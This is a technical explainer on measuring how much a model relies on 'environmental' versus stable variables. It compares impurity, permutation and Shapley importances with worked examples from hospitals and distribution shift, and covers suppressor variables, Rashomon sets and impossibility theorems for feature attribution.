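For impurity importance, the root split on $X_2$ earns 0.125 by reducing the Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0.375. In the branch with $X_2 = 1$, the split on $X_1$ produces leaves with impurities of 0.219 and 0.492. Weighted by their 240 and 160 samples, these average 0.328, a reduction of 0.047. The other branch is its mirror image, and each branch holds half the samples, so $X_1$ earns 0.047 in total. The environmental share is

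$$\frac{0.125}{0.125 + 0.047} = 73\%.$$

If $X_1$ is at the root and $X_2$ is below it, the four leaves contain the same samples as before, so the tree computes the same function. But the split on $X_1$ now reduces the impurity from 0.5 to 0.42, a decrease of 0.080, and the splits on $X_2$ reduce it from 0.42 to 0.328, a decrease of 0.092. The environmental share falls to $0.092/0.172$, or 53%. The total decrease is 0.172 in both trees, so the share changes only because the order of the splits does. A random forest usually contains both kinds of tree, because it considers only a random subset of the variables at each split.

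Permutation importance and Shapley values depend only on the function, so they are the same for both trees, but they vary with the output the analyst looks at. The permutation share of $X_2$ is 100% when the analyst measures accuracy and 66% when the analyst scores the probabilities by squared error. The tree's probabilities follow a linear formula, $0.125 + 0.3125X_1 + 0.4375X_2$. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, shuffling a variable raises the squared error on average by twice its squared coefficient times its variance. The increase is 0.096 for $X_2$ and 0.049 for $X_1$, which gives the 66% share.

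| Measure | $X_2$ at the root | $X_1$ at the root |
|---|---|---|
| Split frequency | 50% | 50% |
| Impurity | 73% | 53% |
| Permutation, accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Permutation, squared error | 66% | 66% |
| Shapley, predicted probability | 58% | 58% |
| Shapley, predicted class | 100% | 100% |

The split also depends on the threshold for predicting class 1. If a hospital treats only patients with a predicted probability above 0.6, the tree predicts 1 only when both inputs are 1. Shuffling $X_2$ then lowers accuracy by 12.5 points and shuffling $X_1$ lowers it by 10, so $X_2$'s share is 56% instead of 100%.

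All of these numbers are calculated correctly. Someone who acts only on the class at a threshold of 0.5 relies entirely on $X_2$, while someone who uses the probabilities relies on both inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, suggests ruling out such differences before concluding that two methods really disagree. Its protocol checks first that both methods explain the same output for the same features, then that they treat absent features the same way, and then how large the approximation errors are. The survey also cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

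### Variables with many values

Impurity importance favours variables that can be split in many ways. A variable with two categories allows one split, one with ten unordered categories allows 511, and one with twenty allows 524,287. The tree-growing algorithm picks the best of all the candidate splits, so a variable with more candidates has more chances to score well by chance alone.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, measured the effect on simulated data. The label was a coin flip, independent of all five inputs, which were one continuous variable and four categorical ones with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. A fair measure should have ranked the inputs equally across the 1,000 datasets of 120 samples each. Standard forests selected the variables with more categories more often, and Gini importance was even more biased, strongly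 toward the continuous variable and those with many categories. Permutation importance correctly averaged close to zero for all five, but it varied most for the variable with 20 categories, so that variable's score in a single run could still be badly wrong.

This bias can easily favor the environmental group. Ward, scanner and billing codes often have dozens of categories and are natural candidates for that group, while the stable group may contain mostly yes-or-no symptoms. The environmental share of impurity importance would then be too high even if the codes were useless for prediction. The even-spread baseline doesn't correct for this, because it depends only on the number of variables in each group, not on how many ways a tree can split each variable.

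A related problem is that impurity importance comes from the samples that grew the tree. Suppose the 800 samples also have a column of random identification numbers, and the tree keeps splitting until every leaf contains a single label. A meaningless column would almost never beat $X_2$ and $X_1$ at the first two levels. Below them, however, it is the only variable left to split on, so it earns all of the remaining 0.328 of impurity:

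| Variable | Impurity importance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| $X_2$ | 0.125 | 25% |
| $X_1$ | 0.047 | 9% |
| Identification number | 0.328 | 66% |

The environmental share rises from 25% to 91% when the analyst classifies the identification number as environmental instead of stable. On fresh data, the identification number's expected permutation importance is zero, because shuffling a column that is unrelated to every other variable doesn't change the data's distribution.

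One remedy is a different kind of tree, which first tests whether a variable is related to the label. Strobl and colleagues got reliable results from such trees, provided that each was grown on a subsample drawn without replacement. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, developed a corrected impurity measure that removes the bias towards variables with many categories and is almost as fast to compute as the original. Permutation importance can use out-of-bag samples, which *ShadowVIMP*, a paper on selecting variables with random forests, describes as those left out when a given tree was grown. Each sample's prediction then comes only from trees grown without it. This protects against crediting variables for memorised noise, but the out-of-bag samples still come from the training environments, so they provide no information about a new one.

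Google's guide recommends looking at several importance measures together. A large gap between the impurity share and the out-of-bag permutation share is a reason to check for columns with many distinct values before drawing conclusions about environments.

### Shuffling correlated variables

Permutation importance has its own weakness because shuffling a variable also breaks its links to the other inputs. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces about as many pregnant men as pregnant women. The model was never trained on pregnant men, so its predictions for them are extrapolations.

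One simulation used a linear target with ten inputs, where $x_1$ to $x_5$ all had a true coefficient of 1. When all inputs were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regression ranked them in the same, correct order. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked this pair above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often above $x_9$, whose coefficient was 1.2. Linear regression still ranked everything correctly, because a linear model extrapolates correctly when the true relationship is linear.

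A smaller simulation shows where the extra importance comes from. The target was $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. All 200 training points lay near the diagonal, so the corners where one input is large and the other small were empty. In those corners, each tree predicted a value learned from points at one end of the diagonal or the other, depending on whether its splits there happened to use $x_1$ or $x_2$. Shuffling moves many points into those corners, so the forest appears to rely on $x_2$.

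A second cause, identified by Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, is that trees select correlated predictors more often while growing. Whether the result is a "bias" is debatable. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* found that correlated predictors received a higher share of importance only when predictors were associated with the outcome, and concluded that this could be a flaw or an advantage depending on the application. In genetics, for instance, the higher share may help researchers find the region that contains the relevant variant.

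For the environmental share, the answer seems to depend on whether the link between the variables can break. Sex and pregnancy stay linked in every hospital, so importance that comes from predictions for pregnant men is an artefact. But suppose $x_2$ is a billing code that closely follows the diagnosis in the training hospitals and may not elsewhere. Patients from another hospital may then fall in the empty corners, and a forest whose predictions there depend on $x_2$ has a real weakness.

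Hooker and Mentch recommend measures that avoid extrapolation. One shuffles a variable only among samples with similar values of the other inputs. Others retrain the model after removing or shuffling the variable. In their simulations, these measures agreed with each other and gave correlated variables less importance. The choice of measure also mattered for a forest trained on real data to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Temperature ranked high by the usual out-of-bag permutation, but quite low when they shuffled its values and retrained the forest.

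These alternatives measure something different, though. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that moving from ordinary to conditional shuffling changes what the score means. Suppose a stable variable $S$ is an exact copy of an environmental variable $Z$ in the data, and a model computes its output from $Z$ alone. Shuffling $Z$ among samples with the same $S$ changes nothing, because they all have the same $Z$. Removing $Z$ and retraining doesn't reduce performance either, because the new model uses $S$ instead. Both measures give $Z$ zero importance, even though the existing model will fail once $Z$ no longer predicts the target.

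Retraining still helps to determine whether a model needs its environmental variables. In the study by Tanaka and colleagues, leaving out the 23 altered descriptors lowered R² by 0.40 on the original problems, so the descriptors were useful until the scale changed.

### Near-copies and the importance of a group

Summing individual importances can understate a group's importance when the group contains copies of the same variable. Suppose a model follows the majority vote of three identical environmental variables, each of which agrees with the label 75% of the time. If the analyst shuffles one of them, the other two still form the majority, so no prediction changes. Each variable therefore has a permutation importance of zero, and so does their sum. Shuffling all three together, however, lowers accuracy from 75% to 50%. Although the model uses only environmental variables, their share of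 the summed individual importances is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

Partial correlation leads to smaller errors in either direction. Take a linear model fitted by least squares in which two environmental variables have a variance of 1 and coefficients of 1. Each has a permutation importance of 2 in squared error, whatever their correlation. The importance of the pair is twice the variance of their sum:

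| Correlation | Sum of ordinary importances | Sum of conditional importances | Pair shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.76 | 7.6 |
| −0.9 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.4 |

The conditional column assumes that neither variable is related to the rest of the inputs. At a correlation of 0.9, its values are too low by a factor of ten because they count only the information each variable adds to the other. Hooker and Mentch note that no combination of the single-variable scores recovers the joint importance. They consider the most reliable check to be removing or shuffling pairs of variables together and then retraining the model.

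*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* defines importance for a whole group. For a group $G$, the analyst applies the same reordering to all its columns, so that the relations inside the group survive while its links to the target and the other inputs break:

$$I_G = \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(\tilde X_G, X_{-G}), Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(X), Y)\big].$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\tilde X_G$ the reordered group and $X_{-G}$ all other inputs. This measures what the model loses without the group when everything else is intact. The paper also defines the reverse, which is how much the group contributes on its own when all other inputs are uninformative. The two can differ when the groups overlap or interact, and Shapley values offer a compromise between them. With only two groups, environmental $E$ and stable $S$, the Shapley importance of the environmental group in terms of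 accuracy is

$$I_E = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(A - A_{\text{shuffle } E}\big) + \big(A_{\text{shuffle } S} - A_{\text{shuffle both}}\big)\Big].$$

The formula for $S$ swaps the roles of the two groups, and the two importances add up to the total accuracy that the model gains from its inputs. This takes four measurements of accuracy however many variables there are, and it avoids adding up individual scores. It is probably the cleanest permutation-based version of the share, but it does not prevent extrapolation, because shuffling one group still breaks its links to the other.

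Grouping also cannot help when a stable variable and an environmental variable are near-copies of each other. If each tree in a forest uses only one of the two, chosen at random, the environmental share is 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points for a forest of 100 trees and 0.7 points for 5,000. Porvatov and colleagues warn that importances generally need many more trees to stabilize than accuracy does, so a forest tuned only for accuracy may give an unstable share. They suggest tuning first and then adding trees until the importances stop changing. Adding trees makes the 50% share reproducible, but it still reflects the random choice between the two variables.

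### Two kinds of Shapley value

A Shapley value requires the model's average output when only some of the inputs are known, and there are two ways to fill in the rest. For a set $T$ of known inputs, the interventional version draws the other inputs from the data without regard to the known ones. The conditional version, which some authors call observational, draws them from samples that match the known values:

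$$v_{\text{int}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_T = x_T\big].$$

The shares of 58% and 100% for the tree above are interventional. The tree's conditional share for predicted probabilities is 57%, close to the interventional 58%, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of only 0.2.

With strong correlation the two versions part ways. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the extreme case. Let $S$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let $Z$ be an exact copy, and let the model be $f(S, Z) = S$, so that it never reads $Z$. For a sample with $S = Z = 1$, the average outputs are:

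| Known inputs | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $S$ | 1 | 1 |
| $Z$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $S$ and $Z$ | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value of $Z$ averages its contribution when revealed first and when revealed second. The interventional value is $\tfrac12[(0.5 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)] = 0$. The conditional value is $\tfrac12[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)] = 0.25$, which is half of the total of 0.5. If $Z$ is environmental, the environmental share is therefore 0% with interventional values and 50% with conditional values.

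Conditional values can also credit $Z$ when it is an imperfect copy of $S$. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through this case for the same model. When $Z$ agrees with $S$ in 90% of samples, the paper's formula gives $Z$, which the model does not read, a conditional value of magnitude 0.2, and the environmental share is 37%. At 60% agreement, the share is still 9%.

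Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version by distinguishing a property of the world from the number entered into the model. In the world, $S$ and $Z$ may have any causal relation. In the computer, the inputs cause the output but do not cause each other, so the effect of setting one input is the average output with the others left at their natural distribution, which is $v_{\text{int}}$. Their argument covers the causes of a prediction, not the causes of the disease or other outcome being predicted.

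In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that each version has a use. For example, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using records of 25,535 people from an American health survey. Body mass index was not an input to the model, so its interventional importance was zero. Its conditional importance was not zero, because it is correlated with the inputs the model used.

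They then compared the two versions on a logistic regression that predicted which borrowers would default. Each applicant could reset up to ten inputs to the average, in the order set by the Shapley values. The interventional order reduced the predicted risk far more than the conditional order, under which applicants wasted changes on inputs that the model barely used.

Conditional Shapley values did better than interventional ones when the aim was to learn about biology. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response from 40 of the genes, and fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one variable from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40, because a relevant gene that the lasso had dropped could still get credit through correlated genes that the lasso kept.

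An environmental share is meant to describe which variables a model uses, so the interventional version suits it better. On the training data, a second model, $f(S, Z) = Z$, gives the same outputs as $f(S, Z) = S$, so every conditional average is the same and both models get a conditional share of 50%. The interventional share is 100% for the model that uses $Z$ and 0% for the one that uses $S$. Only the model that uses $Z$ will behave differently in a hospital where $Z$ no longer follows $S$, and the conditional share doesn't distinguish it from the other model.

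For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend using interventional Shapley values by default and computing them with TreeSHAP, an algorithm that finds exact Shapley values for tree ensembles. They suggest discussing conditional values as well when correlated columns have a meaningful structural link, such as one being a function of the other. They warn that a Shapley value is underdetermined unless the researcher names the version.

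The interventional version has the same extrapolation problem as shuffling, because it combines values that may never occur together. This also makes it open to manipulation. Sarpong and Commey describe earlier work in which researchers built a model that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial ones that popular explanation tools generate. This is a small concern for an analyst who trained the model and a larger one for an auditor who received it from a vendor.

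### Equally accurate models with different splits

Even a perfect measure would describe only one fitted model. The training data often permit many models with almost the same accuracy, and these may rely on quite different variables. In the two-variable example, there are sixteen possible rules for turning two binary inputs into a predicted class. Four of them come within five points of the best training accuracy:

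| Rule | Training accuracy | Environmental share (permutation) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow $X_2$ | 75% | 100% | 30% |
| Predict 1 if both inputs are 1 | 72.5% | 56% | 50% |
| Predict 1 if either input is 1 | 72.5% | 56% | 50% |
| Follow $X_1$ | 70% | 0% | 70% |

The five-point gap would disappear if $X_2$ agreed with the label 50% of the time in the second training environment instead of 60%. Its pooled agreement would then be 70%, so a model that follows $X_1$ and a model that follows $X_2$ would be equally accurate on the training data, even though their environmental shares would be 0% and 100% respectively.

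Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turn this observation into a method. They choose a class of models and a tolerance, and collect every model in the class whose expected loss is within that tolerance of a reference model. They call the collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. For each variable they then report the lowest and highest reliance found in the set. Reliance is the model's loss after shuffling the variable divided by its loss before, so a value of 1 means no reliance. In the table above, reliance on $X_2$ ranges from 1 to 2. (Anyone who builds an environmental share from these ratios has to subtract 1 from each first. Otherwise the rule that follows $X_2$ would get a share of $2/(2+1)$, or 67%, instead of 100%.)

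They applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, so they fitted a flexible class of models to the published scores and asked how much any accurate imitation could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate imitation in their class relied on those variables as much as COMPAS does.

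For small decision trees, a computer can list the whole Rashomon set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) did so for four datasets. In the Bar dataset, the same two features had the highest minimum and maximum reliance, so every accurate tree depended on them. In data on reoffending, features that counted prior offences had high maximum reliance, so they were very important to at least some accurate trees. If features like these were environmental, a large environmental share of importance would reflect the prediction task itself in the Bar data, but could reflect the choice of tree in the reoffending data.

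The share has to be computed for each model before finding its range across models. Adding up the ranges for single variables does not give that range, because the model that relies most on one environmental variable may rely least on another. The set of accurate models can also change with the sample, and *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing importance measures are unstable even when computed over the whole Rashomon set. A quick partial check is to refit the model on resampled data with different random seeds and report how much the share changes, although refits by one algorithm will reach only some of the accurate models. Shares can be compared between models only if the importance measure has a common scale. The bicycle study *From Counting Stations to City-Wide Estimates* treats its grouped permutation scores as comparable only within a model.

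Multiplicity also lets the analyst choose a model with a low environmental share from several that are equally accurate on the training data.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, which they offer as a suggestion and not an agreed standard. Adapted to the split, it would ask for the following:

1. The variables in each group, the reason for each label, and how the share changes if unsettled variables switch groups.
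2. The fitted model and the output under study, such as a probability or a class at a stated threshold.
3. The importance measure. For permutation, this includes the score and whether the analyst shuffled variables singly or as a group. For Shapley values, it includes the version and the reference data.
4. The data used for the calculation, and which environments they came from.
5. Both group totals with their signs, next to the share and the even-spread baseline.
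6. Strong correlations between stable and environmental variables, since credit can move between the groups there.
7. The number of trees or shuffles, and the spread of the share over refits or over other models of similar accuracy.
8. The share for a model trained on shuffled labels. No variable is informative in that case, so an impurity share far from the baseline would expose a bias towards many-valued columns.

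## What a share of importance says about cause and about harm

An analyst who finds that environmental variables carry 60% of a hospital model's importance has direct evidence only that the model uses them. That share doesn't directly show whether the variables cause the disease or whether the model will fail at another hospital. The first depends on what would happen to patients if someone changed the variables, and the second depends on how the new hospital differs from the original one.

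*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates claims of this kind by what it means for a variable to be irrelevant. A variable is functionally irrelevant if changing it alone never changes the model's output. It is statistically irrelevant if it carries no information about the target, either by itself or once the other inputs are known. It is predictively irrelevant if the best model without it is as accurate as the best model with it. It is causally irrelevant if setting it to a different value in the world leaves the distribution of the target unchanged. A variable can be irrelevant in one sense and highly relevant in another, and none of these definitions involves a new environment.

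People confuse these senses in practice. Sarpong and Commey found published papers that took a larger attribution to mean that a feature matters more for the underlying phenomenon, or that read an attribution as how much the prediction would change if the feature increased by one unit. No standard attribution method supports either reading without strong assumptions about how the data were generated.

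### One model under different shifts

A linear example shows how little the share alone determines about failure. Let

$$Y = S + N, \qquad Z = aY + M,$$

where $S$, $N$ and $M$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. $S$ is a stable cause of the target. $Z$ is an effect of the target, as a billing code is an effect of a diagnosis, and $a$ measures how strongly the code follows the diagnosis in a given hospital.

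In the training hospital $a = 1$, which makes this the linear example of Arjovsky and colleagues with equal noise variances, so the least-squares predictor is $0.5S + 0.5Z$. In a hospital with a different $a$, the predictor's error is

$$Y - 0.5S - 0.5Z = \tfrac12(1-a)S + \left(1 - \tfrac12 a\right)N - \tfrac12 M,$$

and its mean squared error is $0.5a^2 - 1.5a + 1.5$. A model that uses only $S$ always has a mean squared error of 1.

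| $a$ in the new hospital | Error of $0.5S + 0.5Z$ | Error of $S$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 |

Using $Z$ helps as long as $a$ lies between $(3-\sqrt5)/2$ and $(3+\sqrt5)/2$, or about 0.38 and 2.62. The model is more accurate at $a = 1.5$ than in the hospital where it was trained. Its weights are the same in every row, and so is any share calculated from the training data. $Z$'s share is 50% by weight and 75% by permutation importance.

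Permutation importance measures harm under only one particular shift, in which $Z$ loses all connection to the patient but keeps its spread. Shuffling $Z$ in the training data simulates this shift and raises the error from 0.5 to 2.0. In a real hospital with $a = 0$, the error is only 1.5, because the variance of $Z$ falls from 3 to 1. Recalculating the importance in that hospital would be misleading. $Z$ is already unrelated to everything else there, so shuffling it doesn't change the error and the environmental share is 0%. But the model still does worse than $S$ alone, because it adds half of $Z$, which is now noise, to every prediction.

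The share is more informative when it compares models that face the same shift. Suppose three hospitals with different values of $a$ each train their own model:

| $a$ in training | Predictor | Permutation importance of $Z$ | Environmental share | Error in training | Error at $a=0$ | $Z$ helps for $a$ between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.8S + 0.4Z$ | 0.48 | 27% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.23 and 2.77 |
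| 1 | $0.5S + 0.5Z$ | 1.50 | 75% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.38 and 2.62 |
| 2 | $0.2S + 0.4Z$ | 2.88 | 97% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.65 and 3.85 |

The model with the largest share is the most accurate in training and the least accurate once the code stops following the diagnosis. This can't be seen from the weight on $Z$, which is 0.4 in both the best and the worst case.

In a different simulation, the summed importance is a better guide than the share. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) generated a target from one causal input, several non-causal inputs multiplied by a factor $s$, and noise of variance 1. They trained linear models at $s = 1$. The model with all inputs predicted better than the model with only the causal input when $s$ was 1 in the test data, and worse when $s$ was −1.

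If the inputs are independent with mean zero, it is easy to work out what happens in between. Let $V$ be the variance of the non-causal part at $s = 1$. The model with all inputs has an error of $1 + (1-s)^2V$ and the causal model has an error of $1 + s^2V$, so the difference is

$$(1-2s)V.$$

The non-causal inputs start to do harm when $s$ falls below one half, however important they are. Their importance, measured by the $2V$ rise in error when they are shuffled as a group in the training data, affects only the size of the harm. Doubling the causal input's coefficient would shrink the environmental share but not change the harm. The environmental sum is therefore probably more useful than the share for predicting lost accuracy, though either one must be combined with an estimate of the shift.

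### Environmental variables that keep a model accurate

A model can also have a large environmental share and never fail. Suppose a laboratory instrument reads $X = Y + D$, where $D$ is a drift that differs between hospitals, and each hospital measures a reference sample to record the drift as $Z = D$. The predictor $X - Z$ equals $Y$ exactly in every hospital, but half of its weight is on $Z$. If $Y$ and $D$ have the same variance, $Z$ has a third of the permutation importance, and its share approaches one half as the variance of $D$ grows.

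The labels can also be misleading. The distributions of $X$ given $Y$ and of $Z$ given $Y$ both change with the drift, so both inputs are environmental under Liao and colleagues' definition, and the environmental share of importance is 100%. Only a joint test would show that $X$ and $Z$ together predict the target by the same formula in every environment.

An analyst who removed $Z$ to reduce the share would make the model's error depend on the hospital, which is the problem they wanted to prevent. If $Y$ and $D$ have variance 1 and the drift averages zero in training, the best linear model on $X$ alone is $0.5X$, with an error of 0.5. In a hospital where the instrument reads three units too high on average, its error rises to 2.75. The model $X - Z$ has zero error both in training and in that hospital.

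$Z$ is a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the target on its own but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another input. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since blood pressure normally rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes a case where a carbohydrate-rich breakfast gets negative Shapley values in a model of diabetes, as if eating it lowered the risk. This is more plausibly suppression than a health benefit, because breakfast raises blood sugar in healthy people too, and a model that includes a blood sugar reading could improve its prediction by subtracting that rise.

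*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how explanation methods treat such an input. Its example task has two classes, one informative input, and one suppressor whose noise is correlated with the noise in the informative input. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the best linear classifier puts a weight of 0.70 on the informative input and −0.71 on the suppressor. By the paper's formula for permutation importance, the suppressor gets 21% of the total. Shapley values can also assign it importance.

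One method in their comparison, the pattern approach, gives the suppressor a score of exactly zero. It scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the drift example the output is $Y$, which is unrelated to $D$, so $Z$ scores zero. The pattern approach is therefore a useful check when a large environmental share looks suspicious. It can't replace the other measures, because an input the model ignores will still get a high score if it is correlated with one the model uses.

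Haufe and colleagues point out that suppressors make the idea of "using" a variable ambiguous. Editing only the $Z$ column of the table changes the output of $X - Z$, so in the functional sense the model depends on $Z$. But if the instrument really drifts further, $X$ and $Z$ rise together and the output stays the same, because subtracting $Z$ removes the drift from $X$. Similarly, importance alone doesn't show whether a hiring model with a large weight on sex is exploiting a relation between sex and job performance or removing the effect of sex from another input.

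A suppressor is safe only while its relation to the other input holds. If a new laboratory recorded only half the drift, so that $Z = 0.5D$, then $X - Z$ would equal $Y + 0.5D$ and the predictions would again include some of the drift.

Another reason to keep an environmental variable is that it can be a proxy for a missing cause. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the target is the sum of two causes and noise, $Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y$, but $C_1$ is not recorded. A non-causal variable, $X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$, carries some information about $C_1$. $C_1$, $C_2$, $\varepsilon_Y$ and $\varepsilon_X$ all start with mean 0 and variance 1.

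With those values, the best model on $C_2$ alone has an error of 2, and the best model on both variables, $1.5C_2 + 0.5X$, has an error of 1.5. If the average of $C_1$ then rises by 2 in a new environment, the error of the causal model rises to 6, while the error of the model with the proxy rises only to 2.5. If instead the measurement of $X$ becomes noisier, the model with the proxy has the larger error once the added noise has a variance above 2. Zuo and Wang's simulations, which fit the models to many training environments at once, show the same pattern. Removing every environmental variable therefore protects against only some shifts.

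### Using environmental variables safely

If the usefulness of an environmental variable depends on the shift, it makes sense to look at the new environment before deciding how to use the variable. Labels usually take time to collect, but input data arrive as soon as the model is in use. Zuo and Wang use these unlabelled inputs to choose which variables the model should include in each environment. In their example, extra measurement noise in $X$ raises its variance and weakens its correlation with $C_2$, and both changes can be detected without knowing $Y$. Their method learns from many training environments which changes like these indicate that a proxy has become unreliable. It improved predictions in their simulations and in two applications, although the gains on census income data were small.

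They also prove that the signs can be ambiguous. Suppose the average of $X$ is 2 higher in the new environment. If a rise in $C_1$ caused the increase, the proxy is very helpful, as above. If a badly calibrated instrument caused it, the model with the proxy has an error of 2.5, while the causal model still has an error of 2. The distribution of $C_2$ and $X$ is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the unlabelled inputs whether to keep the proxy.

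Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, go further and relearn the meaning of the unstable features in each new environment. They use the predictions of a stable model in place of labels. Let $X_S$ be the stable features and $X_U$ the unstable ones. For a target with two classes, the procedure works as follows:

1. Apply the stable model to the unlabelled samples and record its probability for each one as a provisional label.
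2. Estimate how often these provisional labels are right in each class, $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$. This needs no true labels if the stable model's probabilities are accurate.
3. Train a second model to predict the provisional labels from $X_U$.
4. Correct its output for the errors in the provisional labels:

$$P(Y=1 \mid X_U) = \frac{P(\hat Y = 1 \mid X_U) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}.$$

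5. Combine the two models by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of the base rate, so as not to count it twice.

In one of their simulated tasks, the stable feature agreed with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The unstable feature agreed 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The provisional labels are right with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$ in each class. In the test environment, samples with $X_U = 1$ get a provisional label of 1 with probability 0.4, which makes the unstable feature look almost uninformative. The correction turns this into $(0.4 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 = 0.1$, the true probability that the label is 1. The procedure therefore detects that the feature's relationship with the label has reversed, without using any labels from the test environment.

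Ordinary training reached 9.9% accuracy in that environment and the stable model about 75%. The full procedure reached 89.2%, close to the maximum of 90%. On pictures in four styles, such as photographs and sketches, adding the step that relearns the unstable features improved accuracy by two to three points. On a medical image dataset, Eastwood and colleagues found that all methods performed similarly once properly tuned.

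The proof requires the stable and unstable features to be independent once the label is known. If $X_U$ were an exact copy of $X_S$, for example, samples with $X_U = 1$ would get a provisional label of 1 with probability 0.75, and the corrected value would be $(0.75 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 = 1.5$. The algorithm caps this at 1, so it would treat a feature that is right 75% of the time as infallible. Mild violations may matter less, since the method still reached 88.6% on a second simulated task that breaks the condition. The stable model must also give accurate probabilities, which Eastwood and colleagues consider perhaps the greatest obstacle in practice. If its overall accuracy is low, the procedure only needs more unlabelled data.

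After such an adjustment, a model may have a large environmental share in every hospital and still be reliable, because it uses the environmental variables differently in each one. A share calculated for a fixed model does not indicate whether someone will make that adjustment.

### Limits of attribution and the use of direct tests

Even the narrower question of whether a model's output is sensitive to a variable can be hard to answer with attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions for a sample add up to the difference between the model's output for that sample and its average output over a set of reference data, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each use a single feature, each feature gets the attribution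 it would get from its own function alone. SHAP, the most widely used implementation of Shapley values, and integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

The theorems concern how the output responds when one feature moves within a small range around its current value. They assume that the feature varies continuously and that some baseline data lies outside that range. They also assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't.

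Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any number, some model has that behaviour and that number as its attribution. For example, take a model with one input, set to 0.1, and a baseline uniform between −1 and 1. Because there is only one input, a complete method must assign it the model's output at 0.1 minus the average output over the baseline.

Suppose a model outputs 0 for inputs between −0.1 and 0.3 and −1.25 everywhere else. Its average output is −1, so the attribution is 1, although small changes to the input have no effect. A second model outputs 0 outside the same range and rises steeply inside it, from −2 to 2, passing through 0 at an input of 0.1. Its average output is 0, so the attribution is 0, although moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by 1. In both cases the attribution depends on the model's output far from the sample.

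It follows that no rule based only on such attributions can reliably separate sensitive from insensitive models. For any rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

where both are worst cases over the possible models. If a rule is certain to flag every sensitive model at least 90% of the time, there must be insensitive models that it also flags at least 90% of the time. Random guessing achieves the same trade-off. Bilodeau and colleagues apply this directly to spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

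Bilodeau and colleagues show that attributions can also fail outside the worst case over all possible models. For a very simple family of curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the model's response between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets and checked whether attributions identified the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods such as the gradient, which measures the slope of the output at the sample, sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

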